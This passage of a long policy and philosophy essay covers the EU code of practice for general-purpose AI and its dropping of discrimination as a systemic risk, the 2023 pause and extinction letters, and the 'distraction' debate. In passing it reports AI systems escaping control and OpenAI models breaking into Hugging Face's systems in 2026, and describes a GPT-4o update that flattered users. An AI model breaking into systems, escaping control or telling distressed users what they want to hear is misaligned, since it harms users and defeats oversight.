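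In the negotiators' view, the Act separates two questions. The first is whether a model is powerful or widespread enough to bring its developer under the extra duties, which depends heavily on the model's capabilities. The second is what risks such a model poses, and here harm to fundamental rights counts as much as harm to public safety. The negotiators accused the drafters of applying the capability test to the second question too. A company whose model reached most of Europe could do enormous damage by letting it discriminate or spread extreme politics, even if the model had no new abilities. The negotiators added that a code of practice may not narrow what a legislature has agreed.

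The Act's wording partly supports each side. The phrase about high-impact capabilities is in the Act's definition of systemic risk, so the code's drafters didn't invent the second test. But CDT points out that the Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. A preamble can't override a law's articles, but it would be odd for lawmakers to give an example that could never meet their own definition.

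CDT also argues that some discrimination meets the drafters' test. Research found that larger models could be more biased against speakers of African American English, even though they processed the dialect better. If a model's bias grows with its abilities, the risk does depend on capability. CDT adds that reach can make an old problem systemic, since a flaw in a model used by thousands of products does far more harm than the same flaw in one program.

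The open letter responds to the practical argument by saying that all but one of the company frameworks the drafters cited failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. A code built on those frameworks would have the same omissions. The letter also says that such risks depend partly on how developers train and adjust the model, so they don't appear only in finished products. An engineering consortium had already listed hazards for general-purpose models, which suggests that looking for them at the model stage is feasible.

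Two of the letter's signatories, The Future Society and Pour Demain, also campaign on catastrophic risk. In November 2026, after AI systems had escaped control and attacked European computers, they joined another open letter asking EU leaders to fully enforce the rules on advanced models. Specialists can evidently object, without changing jobs, when someone drops a harm outside their main field.

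While other critics wanted a longer list, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) objected to risks already on it. The company, which hosts openly shared models, complained that the third draft enshrined two of "the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while weakening transparency.

### What the final text requires

The final chapter on safety, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has developers identify risks in two ways. The four named risks go straight through to a full assessment. For everything else, the developer works through these steps:

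1. It lists risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code supplies examples to draw on, including non-discrimination, privacy and sexual images made without consent.
2. It examines the nature and sources of each risk. Discriminatory bias is one of the sources named.
3. It decides which risks are systemic. They must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

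If a risk passes, the developer must describe how it might come about, test the model, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and keep monitoring the risk after release. The developer may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. If the risk fails at the third step, none of these requirements apply to it.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by a Dutch organization that took part in the drafting, presents the first step as mandatory for signatories. That is an improvement on the third draft, under which a developer might have ignored the appendix. But the developer still applies the test that led the drafters to drop discrimination, and has an obvious interest in finding that a risk fails it. The list of four risks does cover some discrimination, because harmful manipulation includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics such as race or sex.

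### Enforcement since August 2026

The code had little force for its first year. That changed on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The chairs who led the drafting had recommended 100 for the Office's safety unit.

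The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about the duties the safety chapter covers. The Office also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models.

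By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the questions covered how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. All of these relate to loss of control or cyber-attacks. That was a sensible place to start after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems over the summer. It also suggests that a small office will start with the risks the code names when others are left to the developer's judgement.

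### How reasonable remits leave a gap

Suppose a letting agent in Lyon uses a program that summarizes rental applications. The program relies on a general-purpose model, which writes slightly less favorable summaries for people with North African surnames. The model's developer considered the risk of discrimination, decided older models had the same fault, and did no further testing. The company that made the program believes it falls outside the Act's high-risk categories. The agent handles forty applications a year, too few to show a pattern. The data protection authority and the equality body both investigate complaints, but a tenant who never sees the summary won't know there is anything in it to complain about.

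Everyone involved has a decent explanation for why testing the model for this kind of bias wasn't their job. Someone still should have done it, though no one was legally required to.

The drafting chairs noticed a similar gap inside the AI Office. In a statement published with the final text, they wrote that the office's staff had so many urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They proposed a new unit for this. In the same statement, they called on the EU to fill some remaining legal gaps, such as whistleblower protection, but didn't mention discrimination. They also asked the Commission to make clear that the duties covered only risks specific to the frontier.

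Stephanie Collins's *Filling Collective Duty Gaps* uses a 1979 plane crash as its main example. An Air New Zealand jet on the wrong flight path hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing 257 people. The official inquiry blamed the airline's administrative procedures more than any person. The airline owed the victims' families a remedy, but an airline acts through its staff, and perhaps none of them had done anything bad enough to owe the families one personally. Collins says there is a collective duty gap when a group has caused harm that needs a remedy, but no member did enough harm to have a duty to provide it.

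Finding an individual at fault sometimes closes the gap, such as a careless engineer or directors who should have noticed that their procedures were dangerous. But Collins argues that people don't control the wider setting in which they act, including the evidence they receive and how their organization divides its powers. If everyone acted reasonably within that setting, no individual is at fault. The letting agent is in much the same position.

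Another approach comes from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who argues that anyone who intentionally takes part in a joint project is accountable for the harm it causes, however little difference they made. Collins thinks this claims too much. Two strangers on opposite sides of the world might each intend to bring about a socialist revolution with whoever else intends it. If one of them hurts somebody, the other isn't accountable for the injury. Similarly, a developer in California isn't accountable for what a regulator in Lyon does just because both want AI to be safe.

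Collins's distinction between groups that can and cannot make decisions also applies here. An AI company, like an airline, can give each member of staff a share of the remedy. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, explains how a developer should assign four responsibilities for systemic risk among its staff: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. This should prevent gaps within the company, at least for risks that it has identified as systemic. But the developer, the software company, the letting agent and the regulators in the Lyon example have no common procedure for making decisions, so they can't divide the task this way.

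### Whether other laws close the gap

The drafters' best answer is that the rest of the law already protects the tenants. The Act's rules for finished systems come closest to doing so, since companies that supply high-risk systems must manage risks to fundamental rights. CDT finds several gaps in this protection. A product can contain a very powerful model and still not count as high-risk. If it does count, its supplier must address only risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by providing technical information, and it may be unable to change a bias in somebody else's model. Public authorities must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, but only some private firms have to do the same.

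The third draft made the supplier's task harder. It required model developers to record how they looked for bias in their training data, but CDT notes that they didn't have to show those records to the companies building on their models.

The EU then postponed the rules for free-standing high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products to August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for their national supervisors. For now, the drafters' plan of March 2025 relies on rules that aren't in force.

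Data protection law is in force, but it protects people by regulating the use of their personal data. CDT points out that regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a model, because a developer may be able to make the model anonymous. The law does bind the letting agent, who handles the tenants' details. The two other laws the drafters named help even less here. One requires only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights, and the other doesn't require such assessments.

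The drafters might have done better to cite equality law. EU law forbids employers to discriminate on grounds such as sex, race, religion, disability and age, and its ban on racial discrimination extends to housing. The law also covers rules that look neutral but put one group at a disadvantage without good reason, so the letting agent can't use lack of intent as a defence. Once a claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove there was none.

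So someone has violated the tenants' rights. But equality law mostly works after the event, when a victim discovers the discrimination and brings a claim against the person who made the decision. It prohibits discrimination but doesn't require the model's developer to test for it before release.

Legislators can close such a gap. The open letter also objected to AI-made sexual images of children and of adults who hadn't consented. A ban on AI systems that produce such images took effect on 2 December 2026.

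### Filling the gap with commitments

Collins's own solution starts from promises and other commitments people make to one another. Suppose Bert and Charles have each committed to the other to put on free concerts in the town square. Despite taking reasonable care, Bert drops his piano on Anne's foot, and he can't pay her hospital bill. Collins thinks Charles, unlike a stranger in the crowd, has a duty to help pay, because the two men accepted a kind of mutual insurance by committing to the same end. The duty arises when people have exchanged commitments to a permissible end, harm results from someone's reasonable pursuit of it, and no individual's wrongdoing determines who should put it right.

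The model's developer and the company that made the tenancy program are in a similar position if they have agreed to build the product together. When it turns out to harm tenants, neither can just blame the other, and both should contribute to a remedy. The developer might correct the model while the software company finds and reviews the affected applications. They may object that it's unfair to burden them because of an omission in a code they didn't write. Collins argues that unfairness among those who might help has to be weighed against what the victims need. Air New Zealand's staff shouldn't have to ruin themselves for the families, but they could forgo a pay rise.

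This fills only part of the gap. A letting agent who bought the program online may have exchanged no commitments with the model's developer, and the regulators have exchanged none with the agent or the developer. Collins accepts that her account leaves some gaps. Her account is also about repairing harm, whereas the tenants needed somebody to look for the bias before it harmed them.

A simpler argument may be enough to show that developers should test their models for bias. A developer can test its model and correct it once for every product that uses it. If it has good reason to suspect a problem and can do this at modest expense, it is wrong not to, whatever the code says. Much of what the code leaves open is therefore a gap only in legal duties. A gap in moral duties remains where no single developer could have found the harm, such as when several models with small biases together exclude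 the same people.

### Who counts as a safety expert

The chapter that lists the four risks is titled "Safety and Security". Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to redefine AI safety to cover all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They contrast this with defining safety as the prevention of catastrophes from future systems.

They compare two imaginary communities. One ranks projects by how much harm they would prevent, and advises politicians to consult whoever knows most about preventing it. The other does the same but counts only catastrophic harm. In the second community, work on bias or privacy automatically loses priority, however much good it would do, and politicians don't invite experts on those subjects to discussions about safety.

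Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the second community to prevent less harm overall, and perhaps to be worse at preventing catastrophes too. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such things, so someone who understands one problem may be able to help with the other. They also worry about gatekeeping. Two papers might report similar experiments on a current model, but only the one presented as relevant to future systems would count as safety research. Companies could also advertise their concern for safety while resisting effective regulation.

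The code requires developers to staff their evaluation teams with people who know the systemic risk in question, and outside evaluators to have significant expertise in it. If a developer decides that discrimination isn't a systemic risk, it doesn't have to hire an expert on discrimination or give one access to the model. Experts on rights are therefore most likely to be missing from the testing, though they weren't shut out of the drafting, in which about 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

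One worry is that a broader definition would draw effort away from preventing catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that catastrophe work would still get priority wherever it prevented more harm, but not automatically. They suspect that it won't turn out to have more merit than other work. Someone who disagrees could accept their definition and still put most of the money into preventing catastrophes.

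Their first community can apparently compare every project without spending any time on it, which real communities can't do. A regulator with 36 evaluators might prevent more harm by becoming very good at four things. That would justify a short list of tasks, but it wouldn't justify saying that discrimination isn't a matter of safety.

### The best case for a short list

The code asks developers to define measurable levels for each of the four risks in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. This suits weapons fairly well, because testers can find out whether a model helps a novice through a step they couldn't otherwise complete. Bias is harder to fit into such levels because it isn't an ability that a model gains at some point. It also depends on the task, so no single test could show that a model doesn't discriminate. A model might treat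 all surnames alike when it ranks nurses but not when it summarizes information about tenants.

Keeping the compulsory list short also helps developers and regulators focus. The chairs assumed that between five and fifteen developers would be subject to these rules. If there are ten, each with one new model, the four compulsory risks produce 40 full assessments for the AI Office to check, or about one for each of its 36 evaluators. The code gives about a dozen further examples of risks, and making them all compulsory would bring the total to about 160 assessments, or more than four per evaluator. This would also stretch the developers, since the code considers 20 working days suitable for most evaluations.

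A short list is also easier to enforce. If the law requires a company to consider every effect on society, the company can write a paragraph about each, and a regulator will struggle to prove that the paragraphs were inadequate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects advanced developers to test their models. Adding many loosely defined risks could have made the chapter less clear. Fewer companies might also have signed, because they were free to refuse.

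These are good reasons for keeping the list short, but they don't explain why discrimination in particular had to be removed. The drafters had included it in the second draft after considering whether developers could assess it. Manipulation stayed on the list, though it also depends heavily on who is using a model and for what. The final text also allows developers to use other criteria where capability levels don't suit one of the additional risks, which removes much of the difficulty with testing.

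A lighter duty would keep most of the focus. Every developer could run a few agreed tests for bias and give the results to the companies that build on its model. The maker of the tenancy program would know where to look for bias, and the AI Office would mainly have to check that the developer ran the tests and passed on the results. The chairs suggested reviewing the code about every two years. A first review in July 2027 could add this duty five months before the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect.

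## The 2023 open letters and the charge of distraction

Critics of the EU code complained that its drafters had left a harm off a list. A harsher complaint is that warnings about catastrophe set back the people AI already harms. Before 2023, some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already said that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing current issues. Two open letters in spring 2023 turned this worry into a public dispute.

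### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), in March. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the laboratories didn't act quickly. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

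Only part of the letter is about losing control of AI. It also asks whether machines should flood our information channels with propaganda and whether we should automate away all the jobs. It calls for new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm that AI causes, and watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic. But it doesn't mention discrimination, surveillance or the workers who prepare training data.

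The first work cited in the letter's notes is "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Its title compares the models to parrots that string words together without understanding them. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote the paper, criticized the letter on 31 March. They agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarks, but said that alarm and hype overshadowed them. They listed three present harms that they said the letter ignored: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, and called it a dangerous ideology. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the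 people most affected, such as migrants who face automated border controls.

The reply is unfair about synthetic media, since the letter's first question is about propaganda and the letter proposes watermarks as one remedy. The reply is right that the letter overlooks exploited workers. Its deeper objection is about who sets the agenda. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four who wrote the reply, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Elon Musk had signed the letter, and his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

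Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023) made a similar complaint without attacking anyone's research. In it, women and non-binary technology experts "of the global majority" wrote that technology executives and their publicists had defined press coverage of AI for too long. They asked journalists and politicians to cover more of AI's harms and to consult more people. Someone working on loss of control could have supported these requests without changing their views.

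### One sentence about extinction

The second letter, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories at its release. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that Altman, the head of OpenAI, had not signed the March letter and had complained that it lacked technical nuance.

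A short preamble explained that the statement was meant to open up discussion, because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement contained no request to stop any work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that it was "crucial" to address the harms people already felt, though many more people must have read the statement than the press release. The signatories included the head of Google's centre for responsible AI and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later helped measure how little the two literatures discuss each other. Signing was therefore poor evidence that someone didn't care about present harms.

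Critics mostly objected to the effects they expected the statement to have. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that focusing on a rogue superintelligence "may itself be harmful", because it could distract regulators, researchers and the public from risks such as mass surveillance and disinformation.

### The argument in steps

The distraction argument has three premises:

1. The attention and money available for dealing with AI harms are limited.
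2. Talk of catastrophe draws some of that attention and money away from the harms AI does now.
3. The people who suffer those harms are worse off as a result.

If all three are true, people who talk about catastrophe make other people's lives worse, which is a graver charge than neglect. We can tell harm from neglect by asking whether those people would have been better off if the specialist had never taken up their work. Suppose a control tester had instead taken a job forecasting demand for garden furniture. If the people whom welfare algorithms wrongly accuse of fraud would be no better off, the tester has only failed to help them. But if the tester's campaign persuaded a legal charity's main donor to stop funding the charity's audits, those people would have been better off had the tester taken the forecasting job.

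The difference matters because the defences of specialization in the earlier cases mostly excuse people for not helping. A graduate may turn down the auditing job because taking it would mean giving up a life they care about, but that reason wouldn't justify deleting the auditor's files. Similarly, an imperfect duty to help leaves people some choice about how and when to help, but it doesn't permit them to set others back.

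Still, making someone worse off doesn't always wrong them. If a cancer charity and a donkey sanctuary hold appeals on the same weekend, the sanctuary may raise less than it would have alone. The donors' money was never its own, so it has no complaint unless the cancer charity spread lies about it or took its collecting tins. The distraction argument needs a further premise about how specialists attract attention. A researcher who honestly warns of a danger they have good reason to believe in wrongs nobody, even if an editor drops a story about facial recognition to make room for the warning. But an executive who talks about extinction in order to sink a bill on workplace surveillance wrongs the workers. Häggström reports that some critics accuse the AI safety field in general of this kind of deliberate diversion, and he calls their accounts conspiracy theories.

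Exaggeration falls somewhere in between. Someone who says extinction is certain while privately putting the chance at 5% gets more than a fair share of attention, and those who get less as a result have some grievance.

### Whether the pool is fixed

The first premise is less obvious than it sounds. Newspaper pages and parliamentary sitting days are limited, but a new worry about AI can take space from farming or football rather than from other worries about AI. Häggström imagines two neighbouring fields. If the total attention they receive is fixed, one can gain only at the other's expense. But if interest in the first makes people take the whole subject more seriously, the total grows and the second field gets some of the increase.

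The two sides can look at the same facts and disagree because a field's share of funding can fall while its total funding grows. Suppose AI ethics gets 60% of a budget of 100, and talk of catastrophe then cuts its share to 40%. Its funding falls if the budget stays below 150 and rises if the budget grows beyond that, but someone who looks only at shares will see distraction in either case.

The money for the UK's AI Security Institute would probably not otherwise have gone to work on bias. Without the fear of sudden advances in AI, there would probably have been no institute, and it is hard to believe that the Treasury would have given the same money to the equality commission. The loss to people facing discrimination was the promise to test for bias, which a minister withdrew.

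Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the second premise into four ways talk of extinction might distract from present problems. It might increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, help companies steer discussion towards the future, or lead politicians to legislate for the future instead of the present. For each, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction is causing it, and whether it would harm efforts to deal with present problems.

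They find little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses, though his successor has since revoked it. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but readers can check most of this evidence.

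Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. A developer worried about bias might want to spend the next month removing prejudiced and abusive material from its training data, while one worried about extinction might think that month wasted. The first premise is most plausible at this scale, where a single team must choose between two uses of a month.

*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on why companies and academics overlook deskilling and addiction, also offers rival explanations of why some harms get more work than others, based on regulation and commercial incentives. It argues that companies prioritize discrimination and hate speech because the law covers them, and that academic research has followed industry's lead. The paper leaves testing these explanations to future work. If they are right, a critic who wants more work on surveillance might achieve more by lobbying for a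 law on it than by asking people to stop talking about extinction.

News coverage doesn't fit the second premise well either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news stories with the academic literature and found that journalists put more emphasis on tangible social harms, such as misinformation. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites OECD findings that coverage of synthetic media, child safety, fraud and job disruption is growing.

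### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the best direct test of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely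 these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The distraction argument depends on whether the same headlines lowered concern about immediate harms. The table shows their effects on ratings of those harms. The adjusted P value allows for the many hypotheses the researchers tested, and a value below 0.05 is the usual sign that an effect isn't just chance.

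| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases in concern, contrary to the distraction argument, and one of these increases is the only clear effect. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger third study. The third study had no British participants, so it can't rule out that the headlines affected Britons differently, though there is no obvious reason why they would.

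Failing to find an effect doesn't prove that there is none. But given the margin of error implied by the third study's unadjusted P values, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point scales would be hard to reconcile with the results. If reading about extinction does distract people from present harms, the effect is small.

Häggström mentions an earlier experiment, by Friedrich in 2023, in which people who first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to addressing AI ethics problems. That fits the small increases in the table. Hoes concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones, which is about as much as the data support.

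### What the experiments leave out

The experiments test whether worrying about one kind of harm makes a person worry less about another, not what happens when someone has to choose between them. A participant can rate both kinds of harm ten out of ten, but a foundation that gives all its money to one has nothing left for the other. The experiments also measured opinions after only five headlines, whereas a legislator's staff may have read hundreds.

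*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same distinction, saying that the result counts against a simple hypothesis about individuals but does not settle what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention and agenda-setting. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

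Testing the distraction argument would require tracking resources. Researchers could check whether foundations that began to fund catastrophic risk work then reduced their AI ethics grants relative to similar foundations. They could also count the hours that parliamentary committees spent on each kind of harm, or check whether companies that opened posts for testing dangerous capabilities closed posts for testing bias. Evidence that AI ethics lost resources in any of these ways would support the argument more strongly than another opinion survey.

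Some indirect evidence comes from a 2023 review by Grunewald, which used new policies, Google searches and the funding of AI ethics organizations to examine what happened to AI ethics after the two letters. Häggström says the review points clearly to a substantial net gain in attention and resources for AI ethics during the rest of that year. Swoboda and colleagues summarize it more cautiously as showing that interest grew or held steady. Both summaries contradict the most pessimistic predictions. But ChatGPT was drawing attention to everything about AI at the time, and AI ethics might have gained even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Häggström acknowledges that such confounding factors rule out strong conclusions.

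A more recent study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did make people choose. It tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to find out which would move them to act, for example by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk came last.

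If messages about extinction are the least likely to move people, they probably aren't drawing many campaigners away from other causes. But the study doesn't show that AI ethics messages work better than messages about catastrophic risk. It included none about bias or surveillance, and inequality, the nearest theme, also did poorly. Its messages about weapons of mass destruction belong with catastrophic risk. A message can also take up an editor's time without persuading readers. Trippenbach and colleagues think the extinction statement won more public and media attention than any other such effort, even though it produced no mass movement.

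Overall, the evidence counts against the distraction argument as a claim about public opinion, but it provides little information about institutions. It isn't enough to justify accusing a whole field of hindering others. Accusing a particular person, such as a lobbyist who traded away a privacy rule, would require evidence only about that deal.

### The reverse charge

Some people who fear catastrophe make the opposite complaint, that years of argument about biased chatbots have made "AI safety" sound like a partisan cause, especially to American conservatives, who stop listening before anyone mentions loss of control. If true, this too would be a hindrance, because it would make warnings about catastrophe less effective than they would have been without AI ethics.

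The evidence is mostly anecdotal. The British minister who dropped bias from the AI institute's work kept loss of control among its concerns, which suggests that he found it easier to defend one without the other. But he might have done the same even if nobody had discredited either concern. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms, so their data might show whether those headlines reduce concern about existential risk, but their article evaluates only the usual charge that existential risk distracts from immediate harms. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while those about inequality did best with people aged 25 to 34. A campaigner might therefore want different messages for different audiences, but the finding doesn't show that hearing one message weakens the appeal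 of the other.

Some evidence points the other way. Trippenbach and colleagues report that public searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through both letters and an international summit, and rose only in August 2025, after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. A present harm seems to have raised interest in regulation more than any warning about extinction did. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which the pause letter cites, argues that the harms of existing AI can also worsen other threats to humanity's survival. If so, reducing some present harms is part of preventing catastrophe. Dori-Hacohen nevertheless criticized the letter, telling Reuters that important risks short of extinction don't get "Hollywood-level attention".

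### When a dispute stops being a division of labour

The division-of-labour defence assumes that each side accepts the other's aim as legitimate. Relying on somebody else to do a job makes sense only if you think the job is worth doing and let them do it. The cook at the pool party would have no excuse for ignoring the pool if they thought watching the swimmers was a waste of time and kept calling the other parent away to help with the food.

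This doesn't require agreement about priorities. In the example of the 100 researchers, people could disagree about whether the first harm was two or three times as weighty as the second and still want some researchers working on each. But someone who gives the second harm no weight will think all the work on it is wasted. If they also believe the work itself does damage, they will have a reason to oppose it.

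Some critics of catastrophic risk work hold this last view. In Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres blames longtermists for creating the danger they now warn about. Torres argues that longtermists promoted highly capable AI as humanity's saviour, billionaires believed them, companies began to build it, and the longtermists then panicked at the speed. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* observes that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. In Scientific American, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna call AI's potential to wipe out humanity "imagined" and say the real threat is harms such as wrongful arrests and wage theft.

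If these critics are right, they should oppose the work, and it would be odd to ask them to treat it as part of a shared task. But then they can't defend their own focus by pointing out that others are working on catastrophic risk. They have to show that the danger is negligible or that the warnings make it worse. Showing that the danger is negligible has become harder since 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell was working when she criticized the pause letter. The incident was real, though far less serious than extinction.

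The second claim has some truth in it. Häggström, who signed the pause letter, concedes that the heads of the three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement and kept racing. He adds that until recently it was almost taboo among safety researchers to suggest slowing AI down. This is a good objection to the executives, but a strange one to the pause letter, which asked them to stop.

People who worry about catastrophic risk can also reject the shared aim, by treating AI ethics as trivial. Häggström expected to find this as often as the opposite, but he found less of it. He found an occasional snide remark, such as one in 2020 from the AI safety pioneer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and some comparisons of the two harms. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that being replaced by a more intelligent machine was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but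 that these "need to be confronted urgently". Hinton ranked one harm above the other but took both seriously. Häggström complains that Gebru and Torres later quoted Hinton without the final clause, which makes his ranking look like a dismissal.

He concludes that calls for the other side to withdraw come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Even there, open hostility is rare in research papers, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count showed. He is probably right about 2023 and 2024, but safety researchers may have made fewer such calls because they were getting a great deal of new attention, rather than because they were more polite. People seldom complain about how attention is divided when the division favors them. A researcher who thinks bias is trivial may also ignore the subject without saying so, and a survey of published remarks would miss that contempt.

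Häggström also speculates about why some ethicists dismiss existential risk. They may have mocked science fiction so often that they came to believe the mockery, or they may find it hard to fit a danger that threatens everyone equally into a view of society as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups. He calls this the most speculative part of his essay, and it doesn't help settle who is right. An ethicist could reply that many safety researchers work for companies that profit from making AI sound powerful. His third suggestion is more useful because his own side can act on it. Appeals to people who might live millions of years from now can make the danger seem remote, so he prefers to point out that it threatens people alive today.

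The shared aim sets a fairly low standard. A safety researcher can think that worries about biased chatbots are overblown, and say so in print, without trying to get anyone's grant cancelled. The same goes for an ethicist who thinks loss of control is unlikely. Someone who tries to stop the other side's work takes on a greater responsibility, because if they are mistaken, they will have helped cause the harm that the work would have prevented. They should at least read the best case for that work first.

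The strategy that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend is a harder case. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children, partly because this could create public demand for measures that also reduce catastrophic risk. A campaigner who follows this advice might care about laid-off workers or might only be using them. One way to tell is whether the campaigner would support, or at least not oppose, a bill that would help the workers but do nothing about extinction.

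## Chatbots and users in distress

The news stories that sent people searching for "AI regulation" in August 2025 were about a harm that does not belong clearly to either community's field. Some chatbots flatter users in mental crisis, go along with their delusions or encourage their despair. The same user can both depend on a chatbot and be told only what they want to hear, but one mapping of the research lists emotional over-reliance on chatbots under AI ethics and sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, under AI safety.

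If the people who ought to deal with this harm don't, others can do more than their share to make up for it. Philosophers call this "taking up the slack", and they disagree about whether morality requires it.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users were talking to. Users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, and three days later the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI explained in early May that it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the company released it even though a few expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance,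 but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

The update can't explain all the deaths that were later reported in the news. Adam Raine, 16, died two weeks before its release, and Zane Shamblin, 23, died about three months after its withdrawal. Their families blame the way OpenAI designed ChatGPT, not just a mistake that lasted a few days.

### What the lawsuits allege

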